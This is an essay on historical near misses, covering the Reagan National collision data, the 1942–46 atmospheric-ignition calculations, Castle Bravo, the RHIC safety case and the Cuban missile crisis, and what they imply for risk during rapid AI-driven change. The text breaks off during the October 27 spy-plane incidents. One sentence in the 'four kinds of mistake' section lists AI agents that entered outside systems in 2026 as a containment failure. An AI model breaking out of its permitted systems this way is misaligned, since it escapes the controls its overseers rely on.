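# Historical near misses and the risk of catastrophic mistakes during rapid technological change

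## What a near miss is and what it can show

A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Safety engineers use the term for aircraft that almost collide and tanks that almost explode. Historians and risk analysts use it for episodes with far more lives at stake, such as a false warning of a missile attack or the escape of a dangerous virus from a laboratory. In 1942, physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Since then, enough of these episodes have come to light for scholars to collect them and disagree about what they mean.

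This disagreement affects what past near misses imply about a period of much faster technological change. The older episodes took place when human researchers set the pace of technology. AI may quicken that pace, and some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems that do AI research make AI progress much faster. The risk in such a period depends on how often near misses occur and what share of them would turn into catastrophes. Faster change could raise either number, for instance through time compression, where people have less time to make decisions because technology speeds up and they and their institutions do not. AI could also help people catch mistakes sooner. But all of this assumes some view of what a near miss is evidence of, and safety researchers disagree about that even for ordinary accidents.

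### Two aircraft that pass too close

A near miss begins with an initiating event, which is the fault, error or provocation that starts a sequence that could end in catastrophe. For example, a helicopter pilot near a busy airport might climb above the permitted altitude while an airliner descends toward the runway. A barrier is anything that can stop such a sequence, such as a safety switch, a second sensor, a rule or a person who refuses. In this example, it might be a controller who spots the two aircraft on a screen, or a pilot who looks up. Safety engineers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that Dalrymple (2025) uses in *The right way, and the wrong way, to deal with near misses*. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The conversion probability is the chance that a near miss of a given kind would have become a catastrophe.

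Adding safety barriers does not always make a system safer, because barriers can interfere with one another. Downer and Power's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) includes the case of two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The controller and the automatic collision-avoidance system gave conflicting orders to climb or descend. One crew had been trained to put the controller first and the other to put the automatic system first, so both aircraft descended.

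On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided about half a mile from the runways of Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft (National Transportation Safety Board, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Investigators reviewed earlier traffic at the airport and counted 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024, according to KBIA (2025), a Missouri public radio station. In the same period, they found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of those, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

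The conversion probability of a near miss at that airport comes to a little over one percent if the one collision is compared with the 85 closest passes, and less than one in ten thousand if it is compared with all 15,214. Neither is a reliable estimate, because both rest on a single accident and on a period that investigators examined because the accident had happened. The difference between them does show how much the result depends on what counts as near.

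Definitions of a near miss differ on whether luck must have prevented the accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) offers a definition based on an almost complete progression of events that one further event would have turned into an accident. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh define it similarly, using an accident sequence that runs from an initiating event through increasingly hazardous states to the accident itself. A sequence that stops at any point before the accident is an accident precursor, and a precursor that stops close to the accident is a near miss. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in an abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, add the condition that the disaster was avoided by chance. This condition excludes cases in which a barrier worked as intended, and so makes every near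 miss bad news by definition. The plainer definition, an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, leaves the role of luck open in each case.

Physical distance is enough to identify a near miss only in the simplest cases. In November 1989 the crew of a Boeing 747 came out of thick cloud on the approach to Heathrow, found that they had drifted beyond the airport fence, and cleared a hotel by about 12 feet. Carl Macrae, who tells the story in Downer and Power's collection, observes that risk managers now give much of their attention to events in which disaster was not imminent, such as an airliner landing with only a little more fuel than its emergency reserve. In such cases, closeness to disaster depends on which defences remain. NATS, the British air traffic service, therefore assesses each event twice, once for lost separation in the air and once for lost defences. Its managers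 may worry about two aircraft that kept their full distance if the controller and crew seemed not to have the situation under control.

Counting defences takes judgement. British reviewers of aircraft near misses grade nine barriers in each case, and the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Barrier Assessment* stresses that the weights given to these barriers reflect the subjective view of the people consulted. The reviewers' verdicts often differ from the alarm that prompted the report. Of the 22 reports on the Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet*, 8 fell into the two categories that imply some risk of collision, 13 fell into categories that imply none, and one had too little information to classify. Historians of nuclear crises rely entirely on counting defences, because closeness to nuclear war can't be measured as a physical distance, and they have no board of reviewers with a fixed list of barriers.

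### Four kinds of mistake

The historical cases start from different mistakes, and what can stop the sequence differs with them.

Sometimes the mistake is a flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic that scientists use to conclude that something is safe or to predict the size of an explosion. When a claim of safety rests on it, such a flaw is an argument error. The atomic physicists of 1942 had to consider that they might have made one when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, badly underestimated its yield. The laws of physics determine whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere, so chance played no part in that. The uncertainty was about whether the physicists had got the answer right, and the barriers were other people who checked their work.

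In a crisis, the usual mistake is to misread a rival or a signal. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders had to guess each other's intentions from poor information. On several occasions between 1979 and 1995, warning systems or their operators wrongly identified something harmless as a possible missile attack. Mistakes of this kind can lead to catastrophe within minutes, and many of the barriers that could prevent it are individual officers and officials.

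Harm can also come from a technology that works as its makers intended. Chlorofluorocarbons worked well in refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers had sold them for about four decades before chemists discovered in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Because no alarm signals such a side effect, the important measure is the detection lag, the time between the start of a harmful event or process and its discovery by people who could stop it.

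The last category is failure of containment, in which something dangerous escapes from the place meant to hold it. Cases include the quarantine of the Apollo 11 astronauts, the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, and the AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026. Mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, is a future danger of the same kind. Microbes multiply and software can copy itself, so a small leak can grow.

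### Warning or reassurance

In the 39 months to the end of 2024, the Washington figures included 85 very close passes, about two a month, and no collision. An analyst looking at them then could have concluded either that disaster had nearly happened 85 times or that the barriers had worked every time.

Both readings have respectable logic behind them. Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, traces the disagreement to what people know beforehand. A safety professional already has a rough idea of how many near misses of a given type go with each accident. The risk is then a simple product:

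expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × conversion probability

If the second factor, the conversion probability, is known and not tiny, more near misses mean more danger. Most people don't know this probability, so for them a long run of escapes is a reason to think it is low. Sandman considers that inference natural and rational too, given their starting point. But the inference has limits. A run of 85 escapes would have been very unlikely if the probability were one in ten, but would have happened more than 40 percent of the time if it were one in a hundred.

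He also warns against two versions of the gambler's fallacy. One is the belief that a series of near misses makes an accident overdue, and the other is the belief that it guarantees the next event will also be a near miss.

People can interpret even a very damaging event in different ways. The public saw the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as serious. The industry, noting that very little radiation escaped and nobody died, saw it as proof of how safe nuclear power is. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss. Risk researchers writing for PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, call a near miss "vulnerable" if people conclude from it that the system is fragile, and "resilient" if they conclude that the system is robust. These labels describe how people see an event and can't be used to tell who is right.

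To decide that, we would first want to know what stopped the sequence and whether it would do so again. At BP's Texas City refinery in the United States, a tower released flammable vapour six times in the ten years before March 2005. Operators twice considered the problem serious enough to shut the unit down, and fire crews came out four times, in some cases to spray the cloud so that it would not ignite. These measures gave some protection, but Andrew Hopkins, writing in Downer and Power's collection, points out that each release could have exploded if there had been an ignition source in the area, and no investigation questioned the design that kept producing the clouds. In March 2005 a cloud ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people. A safety switch that engineers test every month is much more reliable than an absence of sparks, so a near miss that such a switch ends is weaker evidence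 of danger.

Judging how near a catastrophe was also means asking how many barriers were left and whether a single fault could have defeated them all. Five remaining checks mean it was not very near if they were independent, but it may have been nearer than anyone thought at the time if all five depended on the same tired officer or faulty computer. In the large historical cases, it is harder still to know what would have happened if the last barrier had failed, and inspecting switches and sensors cannot settle this. One commander's decision to fire a nuclear weapon might have led to a general war, or the other side might have held back.

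Another source of evidence is the record of similar sequences, including those that ended in accidents. This record helps only if near misses and accidents share their causes, an assumption that safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Woodier concludes that whether the hypothesis holds for different types of safety event in health care still needs research. Aviation has thousands of comparable flights, but for a nuclear crisis or a new pathogen the record may contain only a handful of loosely similar events. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) cautions that the methods organisations use to interpret so few events do not guarantee valid knowledge.

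At Reagan National some people did read a near miss as a warning. An airliner had once come within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, reports that a working group formed as a result and recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) move or remove the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, and the NTSB later counted the FAA's failure to act on recommendations among the probable causes of the collision. Hindsight makes it too easy to conclude that the near miss was obviously a warning. Sandman would ask whether places with no accident had just as many near misses, and few people check that after a disaster.

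### What a list of near misses leaves out

The cases from 1942 to 2026 are useful to study partly because together they cover all four kinds of mistake, whereas a collection of nuclear alarms would cover mostly misread signals. They are also useful because they are comparatively well documented, with records that include technical reports, declassified documents, published measurements and incident investigations. However, they are not a representative sample. They are subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes are more likely than others to be recorded or to leave observers.

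The most serious omission from a list of near misses is the disasters that happened. The list excludes them by definition, so the share of listed events that ended in catastrophe is zero, however likely catastrophe was. An analyst who kept only the 85 close passes at Washington and left out the collision would have the same problem. The problem is worse for dangers that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the disaster. Anyone estimating a probability from near misses has to deal with this difficulty.

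The record also lacks the near misses that nobody reported, and there may be a great many. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) put near misses in health care at as much as 7 to 100 times the number of events that harm patients, yet found that systems for reporting them were much less common. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes air traffic controllers who did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport because it did not technically fit the formal definition of an operational error. American pilots who file a confidential safety report receive limited immunity from penalties, and the number of reports fluctuates with such incentives, so Tamuz warns against treating it as a measure of how often dangerous events occur. Governments with nuclear weapons have stronger reasons than air traffic controllers not to disclose near misses.

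Unrecorded near misses distort the two factors of risk in opposite directions. Near misses look rarer than they are, but each one looks more dangerous than it is if someone estimates the danger by dividing known accidents by known near misses. The second error arises because the cases that a barrier stopped early are the most likely to go unrecorded.

Beard, a researcher on human extinction, compares nuclear near misses and argues that they are a systemic feature of the weapons, while most people see a series of freak accidents. Surveys of the nuclear cases develop that argument at length. It is persuasive about frequency, since errors that recur over decades are hard to dismiss as one-offs. But even a long list of near misses cannot show how many would have ended in war, because every event on it ended without one.

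## Two bomb calculations: atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The group already thought its heat might ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei would fuse and release much more energy. Teller saw that a bomb hot enough to do this might also ignite the atmosphere, because nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and that the burning might spread around the world.

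In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called atmospheric ignition a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan and, by Compton's later account, concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely." He soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer on his return. Teller later asked Konopinski to study the problem more fully at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

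The main people who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had been present when Teller raised the danger. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed their work. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that an ordinary academic paper gets more external review than this calculation did, and that the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. By Bethe's account, even Compton never saw the calculations.

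German physicists had a similar worry, about fission rather than fusion. Ord quotes Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty.

### The energy balance

The fullest surviving version of the American argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a classified Los Alamos report from August 1946 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report compares the rate at which fusion would release energy in hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation.

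At bomb temperatures, nitrogen atoms lose their electrons, leaving bare nuclei. These nuclei repel one another because they are all positively charged, but some pairs fuse if they move fast enough. Wiescher and Langanke explain that, of the likely reactions, the one that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) releases the most energy, up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The alpha particle collides with other nuclei and speeds them up. If enough of the energy stayed among the nuclei, more would fuse and the burning would spread.

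But the nuclei also pass energy to the electrons. As the electrons swerve past charged nuclei, they emit X-rays, a process that physicists call bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the air nearby. The three physicists defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation ÷ rate of energy release by fusion

If the safety factor is above one at every temperature, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

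No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the most dangerous case wherever they were unsure. They treated every direct hit between two sufficiently energetic nuclei as a fusion, and every fusion as releasing the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at all temperatures. The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

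The margin of 1.6, small for a calculation on which everyone's life depended, applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so the hot region would need at least that radius to retain its energy. The physicists estimated that heating such a sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most one percent of it would. Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, released about 20 kilotons in July 1945 from the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. Even if one percent of that energy heated the air, the test fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

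Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes the report's conclusion that even impossibly large bombs, of more than 1,000 cubic metres, would not be enough to ignite the atmosphere, because of a further loss of energy. In a very large volume of hot air, escaping X-rays would collide with fast electrons, gain energy from them and carry it away. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton.

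"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the paper had assumed. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

Those experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than was assumed in 1946, and that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. The work was still secret, and Alexander Zucker, one of the scientists who took the measurements, said that nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory recalculated the risk and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could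 sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that setting off the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

On present knowledge, Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere, so it was not a near miss in the physical sense. It is harder to say whether the physicists were justified in being sure of that in July 1945.

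### "Three in a million"

Many accounts say that Compton accepted a three-in-a-million chance that the test would destroy the world. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces this figure to an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan reports the same interview but gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

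Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had earlier written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity.

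The figure is worthless as a measurement of the risk, but it may be evidence of how much risk a senior official thought he could accept. A three in a million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Kent remarks that the figure caused no controversy among the magazine's readers.

When Horgan asked Bethe whether he had thought about ignition as he watched Trinity, Bethe said no, and agreed that he had been completely certain it would not happen. He had worried instead that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. He was more guarded soon after the war, when, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely." Scientists often speak that way when they mean no, so the two statements may differ less than they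 seem to.

Teller was less certain at the time. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. But he described the evidence accurately, since nobody had yet done the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer wanted in 1942.

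At Trinity, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe thought he was trying to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so much bigger and longer than he had expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

In 2026 the episode came up in a debate about slowing AI development, as an example of people who thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Critics object that this version gets the order of events wrong. The physicists raised the danger and did the calculations before the test, and Teller, who had started the alarm, put his name to the report arguing against it. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* goes further and praises the group for its care during a wartime race, but concedes that Ord may be right in the sense that nobody should ever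 bet the fate of the world.

The critics are right that the physicists were not reckless in the way they are in the popular story. But the detailed report the critics rely on dates from 13 months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 but never published it, so it is unclear how closely the reasoning before the test matched the reasoning in the later report.

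Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised the problem of trust in 1946. Before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion, he wrote to Bethe to ask whether a bomb might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but complained that the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak" to someone outside the field. He also feared that the public would react against science if people learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

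### The lithium that was not inert

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Lithium, an important part of its fuel, comes in two main forms, or isotopes, and the designers were counting on lithium-6. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium, another heavy form. The designers assumed that the other isotope, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, and they removed much of it before the test.

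A fast enough neutron can break a lithium-7 nucleus into helium, tritium and another neutron. The remaining lithium-7, which the designers had assumed was inert, therefore supplied extra fuel and neutrons that could make more. Ord writes that it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

Bravo's yield was about 15 megatons, more than 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while other accounts give 6, so the actual yield was 2.5 to 3 times what the designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. No later American test was as large, and lithium-7 became a standard ingredient of American hydrogen bombs.

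Ord uses Bravo to cast doubt on the earlier calculation. The scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion by then, but they still made a serious error. He argues that when the whole world is at stake, the chance of a major calculation error should be below one percent. Given the Bravo error, he is not confident that the physicists met that standard when they dismissed atmospheric ignition.

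The two calculations had different purposes, which weakens the comparison. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate of the yield, which any large error would spoil. To rule out ignition, physicists only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could exaggerate the gains at every step. If they had still underestimated the fusion rate by a factor of three, an error about as large as Bravo's, it would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV. But it would have made little difference at lower temperatures, where the margin was in the thousands, and it would not have brought any real bomb close to heating the air to 10 MeV.

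On the other hand, the Bravo designers left out a reaction rather than just getting a number wrong. Exaggerating every reaction in a calculation doesn't protect against one that was left out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look for other reactions, including some with hydrogen in clouds of steam above the ocean, and found them less dangerous. But by allowing for some less simple mode of burning, they conceded that they might have missed something. Ord's comparison is strongest here, because a group of experts working in secret may all overlook the same thing.

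The Berkeley group also made at least one large mistake about fusion in 1942. Bethe told Horgan that they had thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb and later found it very difficult. That mistake would have led them to overestimate the risk of igniting the air, whereas the Bravo designers underestimated the danger of their bomb.

Bravo is well known because the prediction was wrong, so it is poor evidence of how often such predictions fail. To estimate an error rate, we would need to know how many other predictions in the test programme were right, and Ord does not give that figure. Bravo is a good reason not to assume that expert groups have thought of everything, but a much weaker reason to think that the 1946 conclusion, which later measurements and calculations support, was wrong.

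### When the argument may be wrong

An argument error matters most when someone claims that a risk is extremely small. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg separate the risk that an argument gives from the chance that the argument itself is unsound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

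P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is not. Suppose an argument puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The calculation is then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

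The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the argument until its figure is one in a trillion would barely change the total.

A second argument can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If either argument, when sound, puts the risk at one in a billion, the total falls to about two in a billion. But if both depend on the same false assumption, such as that lithium-7 is inert, the second adds almost nothing.

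The formula is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable count of flawed safety arguments in physics, and the risk that remains if an argument fails is usually a guess. A flawed safety argument also does not make an experiment dangerous. The air would not have burned even if the 1946 report had contained a bad error. Bethe told Kent that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because the conditions for ignition could not be reached in any plausible way.

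Bethe's answer is reasonable if the analysis is sound, but an outsider cannot use it to judge how much to trust the analysis. Someone in Compton's position, who had not seen the calculations, could only ask how often people as able as Bethe are wrong when they are completely certain. The formula does not give that rate, but it does show that justifying a claim of one in a billion requires either a very reliable argument or a separate reason to expect safety if the argument fails.

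### Deciding who checks

Kent found similar problems in the safety case for a particle collider, written more than 50 years after Trinity. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes heavy nuclei such as gold together. Some people worried that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of strange matter, which could absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, gave theoretical reasons to think the danger unreal and used evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

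Kent mainly objected to the claim that these limits were reassuring by themselves. Dar and colleagues put the risk over the collider's planned ten years below 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that limit would still allow an expected 120 deaths. The most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues, one in 100,000, would allow 60,000. In an earlier draft, Busza and colleagues had said that limits as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error," but they removed this reassurance after Kent criticised it. Dar and colleagues had also claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but over that period their own limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth.

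As Kent stresses, these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the real risk could be far lower or zero. The limits also depend on assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave, and neither group calculated how much confidence those assumptions deserved. Busza and colleagues relied instead on their theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient without the limits. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but he objects that the public had heard a different argument and that, as he understands it, the government had authorised the collider partly because of the original draft.

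He also asked how small a risk would be acceptable, which he thought nobody had seriously examined. He compared the risk with those allowed under existing policy on radiation hazards and arrived at a limit of about one in a thousand trillion per year, even without placing any value on future generations. None of the empirical bounds on the collider's risk were close to being that low. He proposed that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the work.

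Ord's proposals for the bomb project are more modest, since wartime secrecy ruled out public debate. The project could have set up a red team, a group assigned to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. It could also have asked a separate team of physicists to analyse ignition from the start, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. Neither would have required telling anyone outside the project. The project could probably have afforded both, as its managers were already paying for several rival methods of separating uranium in case some failed.

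Ord's history contains some evidence that a separate team would have been worth having. American scientists assumed for two years that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle, until British scientists told them about the mistake. The British and the Germans both mismeasured graphite and wrongly ruled it out as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans had no partner to correct them and never discovered their error.

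## The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders had only days or hours to check their decisions, less time than the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air had to check their work.

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on October 16 and secretly debated how to respond for six days with a group of advisers later known as the ExCom. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade counted as an act of war. On October 26 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On October 28 he announced the withdrawal,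 in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. He had the announcement read on Moscow radio because diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. That delay led the two governments to set up a hotline in 1963.

The crisis is usually said to have lasted thirteen days, counted from when Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days, from October 4, when Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba, to December 1, when they left. American intelligence never detected the warheads while they were there.

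### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can follow how opinion changed. On the first morning the group mostly discussed how large an attack to make: an air strike on the missile sites alone, a wider strike that included airfields and air defences, or an invasion. Kennedy ended by saying "we're going to take out these missiles," and left open only whether to do more. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described an option between diplomacy and attack: the navy would stop further weapons from reaching Cuba while aircraft kept watch on the island.

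On October 18 new photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles, which at first strengthened the case for a large attack. But objections to a surprise strike grew during the day. George Ball, a senior State Department official, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared such a strike to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred a blockade and worried about how Khrushchev would react to the deaths of Soviet soldiers. Near midnight the president dictated a summary of the day, saying that opinions "had obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade.

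Some advisers never stopped favoring an attack. On October 19 the military chiefs still urged one, and Air Force General Curtis LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy settled on the blockade over the next two days. According to McNamara's notes of an October 21 meeting, the general who would have run the air strike said it was unlikely to destroy all the known missiles, even under the best conditions.

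Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks." The recordings support his claim that the course would have been different. After a few hours of discussion, the president's stated choice was an air strike, and the change to a blockade took about two and a half days. In a crisis moving ten times as fast, the equivalent would be six hours.

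Other evidence makes the remark less certain. McNamara described the blockade within about seven hours of the first meeting, and the air force needed several days to prepare a strike, so President Kennedy could have ordered a strike on the first day and changed his mind before it began. Robert Kennedy also had reason to present the deliberations, and his own part in them, favorably. On the first evening he had wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an invasion. More time did not make everyone more cautious. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued against any military action on October 18 and for an air strike on October 19. The delay also let Soviet crews finish work on more missiles, so an attack on October 27 would have faced more that were ready to fire.

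Yet an early attack would have been more dangerous than Kennedy or his advisers knew, because nuclear warheads had already been in Cuba for twelve days when he first heard about the missiles.

### What Washington did not know

Kennedy's advisers thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were about 42,000, and they had roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use against an invading army or fleet. American photographs showed some of the launchers, but these could also fire conventional warheads. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed some of these weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992. Until then, most of the surviving American participants had assumed an invasion force would have faced only conventional weapons.

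According to Gribkov, Khrushchev had told the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, that he could use short-range nuclear rockets if the Americans landed and he could not reach Moscow. On October 22 Moscow ordered him not to use nuclear weapons without its approval, and it repeated this on October 27. The order was an important barrier, but it depended on obedience because the warheads apparently had no locks that Moscow controlled. If Kennedy had attacked in the first few days, the order might not have been in place. This possibility is the best argument for the second part of Robert Kennedy's remark, though he died in 1968 and could not have known about it.

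Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba on October 1, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody on the American side knew about the nuclear torpedoes. A fifth submarine carried two nuclear torpedoes, and its captain had instructions to use any weapons to defend Soviet transport ships if they came under attack. The Soviet navy recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade.

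Americans learned most of this decades later. As Soviet officials began to talk, Garthoff warned in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that lessons from a one-sided account may be distorted, however careful the historian. The warning applies particularly to October 27, when three incidents that neither leader had ordered occurred within about ten hours.

### Two spy planes on October 27

Shortly after 11 a.m. Washington time, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The initiating event was the order to fire, which two Soviet generals gave without permission from Moscow after failing to reach Pliyev. Four days earlier, the ExCom had agreed that if Soviet forces shot down a U-2, the United States would probably attack the missile site responsible. When the news reached the ExCom that afternoon, its members took the shooting for a deliberate escalation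 by Moscow, and some wanted to strike back the next morning.

The barrier was Kennedy, who had kept the final decision on retaliation for himself and put it off. An attack on one air-defence site would have killed Soviet soldiers and could have started a wider exchange, but it might also have ended there. By then the military chiefs were recommending a full air strike on Cuba within two days, followed by an invasion.

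Around noon a second U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby, entered Soviet airspace near Alaska. Maultsby had flown towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. He navigated by the stars, and the northern lights made them hard to see. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the heightened alert. Maultsby spent well over an hour in Soviet airspace, ran short of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska.

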